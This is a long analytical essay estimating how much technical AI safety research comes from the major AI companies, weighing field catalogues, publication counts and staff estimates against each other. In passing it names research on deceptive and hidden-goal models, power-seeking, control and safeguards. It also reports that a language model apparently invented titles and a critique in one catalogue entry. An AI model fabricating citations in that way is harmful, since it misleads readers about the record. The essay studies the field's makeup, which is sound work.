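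The team divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent roughly two hours on each entry, or around 140 hours in all. This was nearly as careful as the 2022 overview, which took 75 hours for 24 rows, or about three hours per row. Ten friends then read the draft, and the team asked 50 specialists to look quickly at their own areas. The catalogue uses only public information.

The totals vary within the document. In one place, Arb Research says it gathered more than 3,000 links and included about 800 in the review. The second figure may vary because many papers appear in more than one of the output lists, which add up to about 830 items.

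Comparing editions by their number of links is also risky. The count rose from about 200 in 2023 to 800 in 2025, but Arb Research thought the field was growing by around 20% a year, which would have brought 200 links to only 288. Most of the remaining increase must come from more thorough searching, which the reviewers acknowledge. If they searched companies more thoroughly than universities, or the reverse, the apparent company share would change for that reason alone.

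### Why 48 outputs are not the companies' share

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have 48 listed outputs between them. Dividing this by 700 is a flawed way to estimate their share of technical AI safety, and nearly all of its several flaws make the result, 7%, too low.

The reviewers chose the items in these lists, which are headed "Some outputs", and the items vary greatly in size. OpenAI's thirteen include two websites, each covering many results, and a remark that the company's system cards now contain much of its public safety work. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's can run to 60 pages, but all of them together count as one item, the same as a single blog post.

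At least 27 of the 48 company papers appear again under the agendas, sometimes with a slightly different title. Of these, 15 are from Anthropic and six are from each of the other two companies. OpenAI's paper on the internal "persona" features that make a model misbehave is listed under character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing, as well as in the company's own entry. Removing the repeats would shrink the total and so raise the companies' percentage a little.

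The larger problem is that some company work appears only under an agenda, not in a company list. The entry on safeguards, meaning filters and monitors that run alongside a model, has six outputs. Five have authors at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but only one of those, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, is also in a company list. In the 7% figure, the other four count as outside work, as do Anthropic's study of the values its models express in real conversations and OpenAI's *PaperBench*, a test of whether AI can replicate research papers.

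So 48 is only a count of what the reviewers chose to put on the companies' front pages.

### Iterative alignment, the prevailing approach

The outputs also give a misleading picture of what most people in the field work on. Companies use iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs in training, to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it "in some sense", mostly in teams that train models after pretraining, and that most of the industry funds it.

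The qualification "in some sense" matters because someone on such a team may train a model both to refuse requests for help with a bomb and to write tidier code, and it isn't obvious how much of that work is safety research. The drop from about 1,000 FTEs in 2023 to over 500 in 2025 doesn't show that people left, because both numbers are guesses about a group that isn't clearly defined.

Company staff make up much of the field if all of them are counted, but far less of it if this work is regarded as ordinary product development. A reader can't tell from the catalogues which count is right.

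Arb Research also lists the assumptions under which iterative alignment, the approach with by far the most people working on it, would be enough. These are that language models might become as generally capable as people without getting very dangerous, that their abilities would grow smoothly, that they would not develop hidden goals or deceive people successfully at the first attempt, and that training for what people want would also remove what they don't want. In 2023 Leech and colleagues had attributed a similar theory to the organisations doing this work, but said they hadn't seen any of them state it.

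Some people inside the companies don't accept it either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one of the critiques in the 2025 entry, is by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods.

| Research | Estimated FTEs | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (six entries) | Over 500 | 43 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100 to 200 | 33 |
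| Safeguards | Over 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding | 50 to 100 | 44 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10 to 50 | 17 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |

Sparse coding, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret, has slightly more listed outputs than iterative alignment but at most a fifth of the staff. Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, and a hundred or more work on safeguards, yet the two have the same number of listed outputs. These comparisons are weak evidence about productivity, because the lists are selections and a safeguard that works may never become a paper. But counting outputs gives little weight to the kinds of work where companies employ the most people, such as iterative alignment, which makes up only about 5% of the listed items.

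### Counting authors in two agendas

Two contrasting entries are "Model specs and constitutions", on written rules for models, and "Agent foundations", on the mathematics and philosophy of what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned. Arb Research labels model specs as engineering and agent foundations as "cognitive", meaning work on understanding algorithms. It considers model specs useful if alignment is of average difficulty, and agent foundations useful in the worst case.

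The entries don't give affiliations, so the counts below use each author's publicly known employer when the piece came out. Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic count as companies.

The first entry has eleven items, but one is a remark that Google has published nothing of this kind. Of the other ten, three come entirely from companies: Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. A fourth, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, is a personal essay by Barak, who is also a professor at Harvard. A fifth, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tests models in situations where the values in a specification conflict. It is harder to classify because two of its five authors were on Anthropic's staff and the first author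 was in the company's fellowship programme, which pays outside researchers to work with the company for a few months.

The remaining five are from outside the companies, including a study of how users react when a model refuses a request, a paper on political neutrality, and Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he published the essay in August 2025 and joined Anthropic a few months later. Crediting the essay to his new employer would make it count as company work.

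Agent foundations has ten items, or eight without a research community's website and *Good old fashioned decision theory*, whose authorship is unconfirmed. Most of the eight are forum posts or papers by independent researchers and academics, but two have company co-authors. Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind wrote one with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo. Wyeth and Hutter wrote the other with Jan Leike of Anthropic and Jessica Taylor, an independent researcher. It extends the paper on agents reasoning about other agents that Larks put among the five best of 2016. Leike has worked at three AI companies since 2016.

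| Entry | Items counted | Any company author | First author | Fraction of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model specs and constitutions | 10 | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |

In the first row, a company counts as the first author of its own official documents, and the Anthropic fellow counts as an outsider. Counting the fellow as staff would raise the first-author share to 50% and the fractional share to 46%. If the unconfirmed piece in the second row is company work, the any-author share would become three in nine. With so few items, one judgement can move a result by ten percentage points or more.

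Still, the difference between the entries is large under every rule, and figures of 40 or 50% understate the companies' part in model specs. Two of the items are the rules that real products are supposed to follow, and outsiders would have much less to study without documents like these. The company names mean less in agent foundations, because the papers did not require a company's models or computers. Hutter was working on the theory of ideal agents two decades before he joined DeepMind, and Leike was his doctoral student.

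Even so, agent foundations, one of the areas furthest from product work, has an any-author share well above 7%. The figure for the whole catalogue depends on the mix of agendas, so it could fall almost anywhere between these two entries or outside them. It would depend mostly on interpretability, which makes up about a quarter of the listed items, and evaluations, which make up more than a fifth.

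### How reliable the catalogues are

Soon after the 2025 edition came out, someone from AE Studio, a firm that funds its own alignment research, wrote that the firm's entry was partly made up. The three listed outputs had working links, but their titles, though plausible, matched nothing the firm had published. The listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not seem to exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The person suspected that a language model had made up these details and couldn't tell how many other entries had the same problem.

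Arb Research used language models to extract titles and other details, one simple task at a time, and said that it watched the results closely, but some errors evidently remained. A wrong title probably does little harm to a count by institution, since a correct link still leads to the right organisation. An invented critique is worse, because it gives readers the impression of a debate that never took place. The list on attacking models to find their weaknesses also contains two Anthropic projects twice each, so even the number of items within one agenda needs checking.

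Some of the verdicts are blunt, given that they are based on two hours' work. In one version, Arb Research wrote that the Chinese companies "don't attempt to be safe", while another version reads "often don't".

Coefficient Giving, which funded the review, is among the funders of at least 25 of the 70 or so agendas, under its current name or its former one, Open Philanthropy. Its funding has therefore already influenced what there is to catalogue. It also has personal ties to the companies. The review lists Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith under Anthropic. None of this points to a clear bias for or against companies. The profiles link to harsh criticism of Anthropic, and Leech complained in a separate editorial that companies don't disclose enough about their safeguards.

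The reviewers worried most about another bias, toward work that people can already write a paper about. Arb Research said it tried to include early and hard-to-explain work but mostly failed, and ended up with "legible work on legible problems". This leaves out theorists with half an idea and no results, which makes the company share look too large. It also leaves out engineers' fixes that go straight into products and internal experiments that companies decide not to release, which has the opposite effect.

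Near its end, the review lists a few organisations that were active in 2025 but had no public technical safety output that the reviewers knew of. One is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, where he had co-led Superalignment. A count of papers would miss any safety research its staff did that year.

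## Publication counts that test the reviews' picture

The catalogues can't show how much of the field's work comes from companies, because the reviewers chose what to include. Several researchers have instead set a rule for what counts as a safety paper and counted every paper that fits it. Their figures for the companies' share range from about 5% to nearly 40%, mostly because they disagree about what belongs to the field.

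### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety research that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. As a donor, Larks had worried about the same thing.

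A paper counted as safety research if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This definition leaves out work on correcting systems already in use, protecting models from theft, and deleting individuals' private data from a model.

A paper counted for a company if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Delaney and colleagues went through the three websites by hand and searched titles on the preprint server arXiv for safety terms. They left out Google Brain's papers from before April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind. They assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the one topic that fitted it best.

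| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers | Expected change in company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internals into concepts people understand | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays high |
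| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they actually believe | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | Build AI in a fundamentally safer way, for example with formal proofs | 2 | Little |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Some increase |
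| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately create small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Little |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it wants to | 0 | Some increase |

The first version of the count included only 61 papers because faulty code had thrown out relevant ones. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary of that version, lists three topics with no company papers. The corrected count has two such topics, so the absence of papers on a topic may only mean that the search missed them.

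The zero for multi-agent safety is also partly an effect of the search. DeepMind has a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues knew about this work, but it didn't meet their criteria, for example because the first author was elsewhere or the title contained none of the search terms. The zero for control is easier to believe, because they knew of only one paper explicitly about control, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood.

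Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17, but the 17 seems to be left over from the first version, since the corrected total is 19. Even if both additional papers came from other companies, Anthropic would still have written 63%. Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic's lead might have more to do with its own values and history than with incentives that all companies share.

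Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found that the count missed about half of the company's output on the subject. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the count, he listed three missing papers and two blog posts that he considered as good as Anthropic's regular "Circuits Updates". The count included those updates because Anthropic's website calls them papers. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. His reply is reasonable, but under this method Anthropic's lead in interpretability depends partly on what each company calls a paper.

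A count of company papers alone cannot show the companies' share of the field, even if the count is complete. Their 80 papers would be half of all safety papers if outsiders wrote 80 in the same period, but a tenth if outsiders wrote 720.

One commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, still took the small number of company papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens elsewhere. When Stein-Perlman asked why, Cirstea replied that outsiders might well have published more papers on unlearning alone. He may be right, but his argument then depends on a guess about how much outsiders have published. Greenblatt thought counting papers was a bad way to approach the question. His impression was that the amount of research outside the companies was competitive with the amount inside, and that the outside research had probably done more for safety.

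### What a company gains from each topic

Delaney and colleagues knew that companies don't publish everything, so they also asked what a company stands to gain from each kind of research. They considered its reputation, present and future regulation, and the usefulness of its products. They left out the values of founders and staff because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of topic, and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

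Human feedback does well by all of these measures, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or tell them how to commit crimes, and much better at doing what they ask. The benefits are largest for methods that already work, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put less into speculative ones such as debate, which Larks had admired in 2018.

Businesses have less obvious reasons to fund interpretability research. Customers hardly notice it, though it may attract talented researchers, and people who understand a model better may find ways to improve it. A company that can explain its models will find it easier to comply with rules that require explanations, but showing that explanations are possible may also bring those rules sooner.

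Passing an evaluation reassures regulators and customers, so companies have a reason to do research on evaluations and design their own, but they may design ones that are easy to pass. Hiring another organisation only partly solves this, because companies may prefer whichever one has the easiest tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggested that governments and philanthropists support research on evaluations regardless of how much companies do.

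Research on some topics could hurt the company that does it. Training a deceptive model in order to study it may alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which could count against the company in court after an accident. Reducing a model's tendency to seek power may make it less useful, because managing a supply chain takes much the same planning and persistence as seeking power. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

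For these reasons, Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, universities or philanthropists stepped in. A commenter asked why control wasn't on the list, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to gain little from it. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed it was promising, because they saw no conflict with the companies' interests.

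The prediction about model organisms has held up poorly. Within a year, Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it, and OpenAI had published a paper on the "persona" features behind misbehaviour, for which it deliberately trained models on bad examples. Delaney and colleagues had made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered this kind of work, but OpenAI's paper fits their reasoning less well. Commercial incentives may predict which methods end up in products better than they predict which experiments researchers publish.

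### Companies next to universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts university papers as well as company papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability.

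Their definition of safety covers a product's whole life, from training to everyday use, and takes in bias, privacy and policy. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "fairness" and "testing". One of OpenAI's small language models then removed papers that weren't really about safety and assigned the rest to eight topics. (The paper gives different names for the model in different places.)

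Most results use fractional credit, and an author with several affiliations counts for one of the eleven institutions if any of those affiliations is on the list.

| Papers | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, whole papers | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety and reliability, fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |

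Safety makes up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities'. So within this group of institutions, companies produce a somewhat larger share of the safety research than of generative AI research overall.

The companies' 37% share would be much lower in a broader sample. This one includes papers from Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua, Redwood, MIRI and government institutes only when their staff wrote with someone at one of the eleven institutions. Under fractional counting, the eleven account for 693 of the sample's 1,178 papers, and co-authors elsewhere account for the other 485. If none of those co-authors worked at a company, the companies' share of all 1,178 would be about 22%.

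Strauss and colleagues' choice of sources also raises the company figure. Their database, OpenAlex, has no papers from Anthropic and omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, so they added research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, including blog posts. They didn't add research from Meta's website or blog posts by university researchers.

Company and university papers differ more clearly in their topics than in their totals. Company papers concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both topics have grown quickly. Work on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Few papers from either group deal with harms that appear once a product is in use. Strauss and colleagues found terms linked to high-risk uses and behaviours in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers, counted fractionally.

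The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8. On medical uses the counts were 53 and 9, but on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, they were nearly even at 28 and 24. These counts depend on the search terms. The medical search used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper about health advice that contained none of them.

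Only four papers in the database deal with moderation and filtering, although companies run such systems on their products every day. Arb Research's entry on safeguards has a similar mismatch between staff and published work.

Strauss and colleagues think companies neglect everyday harms partly for commercial reasons and partly because of a philosophy that concentrates on unlikely catastrophes and treats the model itself as the source of danger. Delaney and colleagues counted only research on large-scale risks, so they could not have found this gap. If a company stopped all its work on bias, it would look less committed to safety in Strauss and colleagues' broader count but no different in Delaney and colleagues'.

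### Citations and the fall in publications

Companies look far more important when measured by citations. Their generative AI papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for papers from the universities. For safety papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies lose most of their lead when only the number of safety papers is counted, though Google DeepMind still publishes more than any of the universities.

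A few famous papers can dominate such totals. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper has about 13,000 citations, more than the 8,127 for all of Anthropic's generative AI research, but Strauss and colleagues noticed that the paper was apparently missing from their data. Including it would increase the companies' lead. However, people trying to build better chatbots also cite InstructGPT, so its citations are a poor measure of its influence on safety research. Strauss and colleagues also point out that universities may have developed the basic ideas that highly cited company papers refine.

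They also write that corporate concentration is growing, but their paper counts don't clearly show it. Generative AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, most steeply at DeepMind. Tighter rules on what company researchers may publish could explain some of DeepMind's fall. If so, publication counts will understate any move of research into companies while it is happening.

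### Safety as a share of a company's output

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post that also appeared on LessWrong, is about safety's share of a company's publications. That share can rise while the company's share of all safety publications falls, or the reverse.

The author collected the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and the papers in DeepMind's online index. A Gemini model then used only each item's title to estimate the probabilities that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company.

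| Company | Items | Years | Safety's share of the company's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 2016 to 2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 | 2021 to 2025 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | 2023 to 2025 | Rising slightly |

Anthropic's fall surprised the author most, since many people in AI safety think it cares about safety more than any other company does. The author concluded that this reputation comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

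A count of 145 blog posts is weak support for that conclusion. A commenter pointed out that the count seemed to have missed Anthropic's separate blog for alignment research, and listed more than a dozen posts that appeared only there. If a company moves its safety posts to a specialist blog, this method makes it look less interested in safety. The author also suggested that Anthropic's product builders may just have become more vocal. The comparison with DeepMind is even weaker, because DeepMind's index lists papers, many of them about science that has little to do with its Gemini models.

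Even if Anthropic's decline is real, it doesn't show that safety research is moving out of companies. Suppose a company publishes 40 items, 20 of them on safety, while everyone else publishes 80 safety papers. Safety is 50% of the company's output, and the company produces 20% of all safety research. If the company later publishes 100 items, 30 of them on safety, and everyone else still publishes 80 safety papers, safety falls to 30% of its output but its share of safety research rises to 27%.

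### Counts that start from the whole field

In their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel tried to list all research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They included only papers motivated by concern about such systems, and left out any that someone would probably have written without that concern. Their coverage was most complete for 17 organisations with a focus on safety, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Together, the 17 had produced about 360 papers, books and reports since 2016.

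The publication count gave each organisation associated with a paper equal credit, whether its staff wrote the paper or it only paid for the work. The largest producers of technical research included CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. This agrees with Larks's 2018 edition, in which companies already did a substantial part of the technical work.

The database can't establish a trend. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and Riedel and Deibel didn't know why. Papers from all organisations fell less, from 92 to 82, and that total rose when blog posts were included. Riedel and Deibel had probably not yet seen some of the 2020 papers, and they advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of the data.

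Jacob Steinhardt found a problem that affects the companies' share more directly. Dan Hendrycks was the first author of two papers from the same year on making image recognition more robust. The database included *AugMix*, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but left out the other paper, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. Riedel replied that neither was clearly about transformative AI and that he would now leave out *AugMix* as well. Steinhardt thought that applying this standard consistently would remove about half of the DeepMind papers. Outsiders have difficulty telling what motivated a paper, so they can easily end up judging it by the name of the organisation instead.

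The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a trained model to find relevant articles among hundreds of millions, so it does not have to judge motives. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, its staff had to write their own, very broad definition of AI safety because the field has no widely accepted one. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 and mentions clusters of work on data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning.

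A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. The newest data, in ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, only about 1% of the total under ETO's definition, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten most productive companies.

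Differences between the two editions are not reliable evidence that Google lost its lead. American authors contributed to roughly 13,500 articles in the older edition, 30% of the total, but only 11,829 in the newer one. A real decline of that size is very unlikely, because the two periods share five of their six years and the newer one replaces a quiet year with a busy one. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains the drop.

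### Conference papers up to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the most informative recent count. It covers papers from every institution at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and gives results under two attribution rules. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of the total) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). In 2026, the first two conferences alone accepted 999 (8.3%).

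If each paper counts only for its main organisation, Google DeepMind has 42 papers, just behind Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46, and MATS, with 48. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, many of them at companies. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind has 107. Company researchers often co-write or supervise work that someone else leads, as DeepMind researchers did with FHI in 2020.

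The count covers about 2,300 safety papers with full text available. About 600 of them have a confirmed link to an organisation or funder that specialises in safety or does a good deal of safety work. The percentages below are the any-author figures divided by each of these totals.

| Company | Papers with an author there | Share of all 2,300 | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 5% | 18% |
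| OpenAI | 74 | 3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 2% | 9% |
| All three, at most | 232 | 10% | 39% |

The last row is a maximum because it counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of the companies. So the three companies together contributed to between 5% and 10% of all safety papers at these conferences, but to between 18% and 39% of those from the specialist part of the field. The field reviews mostly describe the specialist part, so the higher range is a better check on their picture.

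Even that range may be too low for Anthropic, which publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website without submitting it to a conference. Counts of conference papers also leave out system cards and most blog posts. But the any-author rule tends to give companies higher figures than the other rules.

The trend doesn't favour the companies as clearly as the reviews might suggest. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a specialist organisation or funder, compared with about a quarter over the whole period. Nine papers are too few to conclude much from, but that share has continued to shrink slightly as the field has grown. Many of the newer papers must come from researchers with no visible tie to the older safety groups or to the three companies. The companies could have grown quickly and still have a smaller share of everything that now counts as safety research.

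### Where the counts and the reviews differ

The table sets each count beside the closest comparable finding in the reviews.

| Count | Agreement with the reviews | Clash with the reviews | What explains the clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Interpretability is about a quarter of company papers, and about a quarter of Arb Research's listed items | Human feedback is 39% of company papers, but iterative alignment is only 5% of Arb Research's items | The sample contains only companies, and "human feedback" covers a wide range of training methods |
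| Strauss and colleagues | Companies publish little about the filters and monitors they use | Companies have 37% of the papers, against the 7% from dividing their listed outputs by Arb Research's total | The sample has eleven large institutions and no nonprofits, while Arb Research's company lists are selections |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | OpenAI still publishes safety research without a successor to Superalignment | Safety is a falling share of Anthropic's output, yet Anthropic has the longest company list in the 2025 review | The count measures safety's share of a company's work, and seems to miss Anthropic's alignment blog |
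| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | DeepMind and OpenAI were already major producers before 2021 | GCRI and CSER roughly match DeepMind in Larks's 2018 sections, but are not among the largest producers of technical work here | The database separates technical research from strategy and policy |
| ETO | Universities produce a great deal of the work | OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten most productive companies | "Safety" includes fairness, explainability and data poisoning |
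| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Company staff co-write many papers that outsiders lead | The three companies have a part in at most 10% of papers, against half of the items on model specifications | Most of the papers have no link to a specialist safety organisation, and model specifications are a topic that companies created |

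## Staff estimates and the movement of researchers

Publication counts miss anyone whose work stays inside a company, so counting people should better show where safety research happens. But the companies don't disclose how many safety staff they have, so outsiders have estimated the numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, publications and guesswork. Estimates of the companies' share of the field's researchers range from a seventh to about half, depending on who is included.

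### McAleese's counts of the field

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. He found organisations with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated research tool, then went through their websites. He estimated each organisation's FTEs by intuition after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent output. At the companies, he counted teams that seemed to work full-time on safety or interpretability, so the total excludes people there who spend only some of their time on safety.

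| Organisation | 2022, Larsen and Lifland | 2022, McAleese | 2025, McAleese |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 to 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Anthropic | About 35, all technical staff | 15 | 40 |
| The three companies | 85 to 90 | 55 | 85 |
| Whole field | Not given | 277 | 620 |

By McAleese's estimates, the three companies gained 30 safety researchers between 2022 and 2025, but their share of the field fell from 20% to 14%. The real fall may have been steeper, because his 2022 total includes 80 people in an "other" row, such as independent researchers and students, and the 2025 list has hardly any such people. Without that row, the companies' share in 2022 was 28%.

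The growth in company staff is less certain than the fall in their share. If Larsen and Lifland's figures are the starting point, staff at the three companies didn't grow at all. Their figures differ from McAleese's mostly because they counted Anthropic's staff more broadly. McAleese's ranges for 2022 were also very wide, from 5 to 60 people for DeepMind alone.

The companies' share fell mainly because many organisations started outside them. Those founded since the start of 2023 account for about 240 of the 620 people in 2025. The largest employer in the table is a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has 31, and the interpretability start-up Goodfire has 29.

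A commenter named Ben, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many academics do such work without calling it AI safety. McAleese agreed. The company numbers may also be too low, because another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

McAleese's graph of the field's history can't show when safety staff arrived at the companies, because he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. The graph therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year three people founded it.

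### How the total changes with the definition

In 2026 a columnist asked the companies for their staff numbers and got none, so she commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. The firm found 373 people in safety roles among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026). Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure from a few months earlier.

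Most of that difference probably comes from the definition. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for anyone whose work helps make AI safe for people to use. It counted security staff, people who try to keep chatbots from worsening a user's psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, who are outsiders paid for finding flaws.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but they wouldn't give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may be true, but it makes the number of safety staff almost impossible to check.

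The widest definition adds the teams that train models after pretraining, which Arb Research put at more than 500 FTEs. The table below applies each definition to the companies and keeps McAleese's figure of 535 people for everyone else.

| Company staff who count | Number | Company share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety teams at three companies | 85 | 14% |
| All the safety roles Glass.ai found at four companies | 373 | 41% |
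| The 85, plus 500 post-training staff | 585 | 52% |

The last two shares are too high, since nobody has counted safety staff at universities as broadly. If an engineer who refines a chatbot's refusals counts, then a professor whose students make image recognition more reliable surely does too. Some of the 85 may also be among the 500. Still, the choice of definition changes the companies' share far more than anything that happened between 2022 and 2025.

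A newer count should be available soon. In spring 2026 a contractor for the training programme MATS tried to list every AI safety organisation with its headcount and spending, and MATS expects to publish the results. The contractor described some of the difficulties in a blog post, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (deathisbad, 2026). For example, one man appeared in a senior position at four organisations because he had funded many of them, and the contractor, who had spent weeks on AI safety, was not on any organisation's staff list.

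Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, is even harder to classify. deathisbad estimated that it had about 50 employees and found that it had published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. If all 50 are safety researchers, its safety team is larger than McAleese's estimate for Anthropic's, but they could equally be ordinary AI developers.

### Following names from one review to the next

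The field reviews name researchers who moved, but famous people get most of the attention, and a list of their moves into companies could make almost any trend look dramatic. Larsen and Lifland's 2022 review provides a small sample that avoids this problem. It listed four academic labs by the names of the people who ran them: Sam Bowman, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Steinhardt. By 2025, Arb Research listed Bowman under Anthropic, and McAleese recorded that his group at New York University had closed in 2024. The other three still had university groups of 9 to 15 people each.

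One in four is far from an exodus, though four labs are too few to establish a rate for the field. Moves by less senior people are harder to follow. Tamera Lanham did the summer project on externalized reasoning that turned up under Anthropic's name a year later. She had joined the company and taken the idea with her, becoming first author of its 2023 paper on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

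The careers below include moves in several directions. These people are prominent enough for their jobs to be public knowledge, so they are not a representative sample.

| Person | Career | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | CHAI, then DeepMind | Into a company |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, later Anthropic | Into a company |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, then Anthropic | Into a company |
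| Jan Leike | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic | Between companies |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, then the US AI Safety Institute | Out, then into government |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, DeepMind, the UK institute, then Resolution | Between companies, into government, then out |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, then METR | Out of a company |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, then the AI Futures Project | Out of a company |

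Christiano and Irving moved into government in 2024. By September 2026 Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, which he had co-founded, according to Arab 48's *باحثون يحذرون من سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a news report on warnings from current and former company researchers. Barnes kept her team when she moved in 2023. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* traces METR to the evaluation work she ran at the Alignment Research Center.

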